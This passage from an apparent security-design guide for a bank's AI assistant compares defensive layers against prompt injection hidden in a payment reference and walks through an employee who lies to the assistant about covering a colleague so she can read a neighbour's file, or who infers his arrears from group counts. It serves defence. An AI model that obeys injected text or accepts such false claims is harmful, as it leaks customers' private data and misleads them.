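|---|---|---|---|
| Access scoping | Attempts to fetch another customer's records | The reference, because the payment is hers | A false message, or a leak of her own data |
| Input filter | Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions | Text that resembles a routine notice | The same |
| Marking the reference as data, and a model trained to respect the marks | Most of the remaining instructions | Those that the model still follows | The same, but less often |
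| A separate reading model with no tools | Attempts to send data or start another search | A false description of the payment | A false message that might persuade her to give away her own data |
| Lists of permitted links and telephone numbers | The fake website's address | A message with no link or number | A false warning or a request for her password |
| Guard model on the answer | An open request for her password | A vague warning about her account | Worry, or a bad decision based on the warning |

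The input filter, the trained model and the guard model all rely on the meaning of text, so the same harmless-looking wording may get past all three. The link list and the limits on tools don't depend on meaning and fail only if their code or settings are wrong, so they complement the guard model better than a second guard would.

Checks on account numbers and figures don't help here, because a false warning may contain neither. The customer might believe the bank has frozen her account and miss a payment while she waits. For simple questions, the app can show her the reference directly, labelled as the sender's words, so it doesn't appear to come from the bank.

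### An employee who wants a neighbour's file

An employee on the credit desk handles card limits. She wants to read the file of a neighbour who has a mortgage with the lender, which is outside her remit. When the assistant refuses, she says she is covering for a colleague on the mortgage desk.

The input filter will probably let her message through, since a mortgage adviser could legitimately send the same words. The model may treat her claim as true and request the file. The access check then looks up her permissions and returns nothing, so she learns nothing from the file. The app should show her the same neutral message it would show if the person whose file she requested had no account. If she really is covering for a colleague, a manager can extend her permissions in the staff system.

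The model might still invent a balance for him, but the output check on figures can block it.

The other layers matter more if the access check has a gap, for example if the program saves an answer without recording who may read it. The output check would block the last digits of a card number that doesn't belong to the file the employee has open, but it could miss a sentence saying that another customer is behind on his mortgage. A guard model wouldn't reliably catch that sentence either, because mortgage staff read similar ones every day.

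She could also ask about a group of customers, such as how many people at the neighbour's address have missed a payment. If only he lives there, the count reveals whether he has. The program can block counts of groups smaller than, say, ten people, but she could still compare two larger groups that differ only by him. Restricting staff to a fixed list of reports prevents this because they can't choose the groups themselves.

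Alerts work better against a dishonest employee than against an outside attacker. The employee has to log in under her own name, each refused request leaves a record, and she could lose her job. A few attempts to open files outside her remit are enough to justify a conversation with her manager.

If the neighbour has a credit card instead of a mortgage, his file may be among the 40,000 she is allowed to open. Every layer would then let her read it, because neither her request nor the answer breaks a rule the program can check. The lender can narrow her access to customers with an open case assigned to her, which might leave a few dozen files. For those, it has to rely on reviewing the log of what she opened and why.
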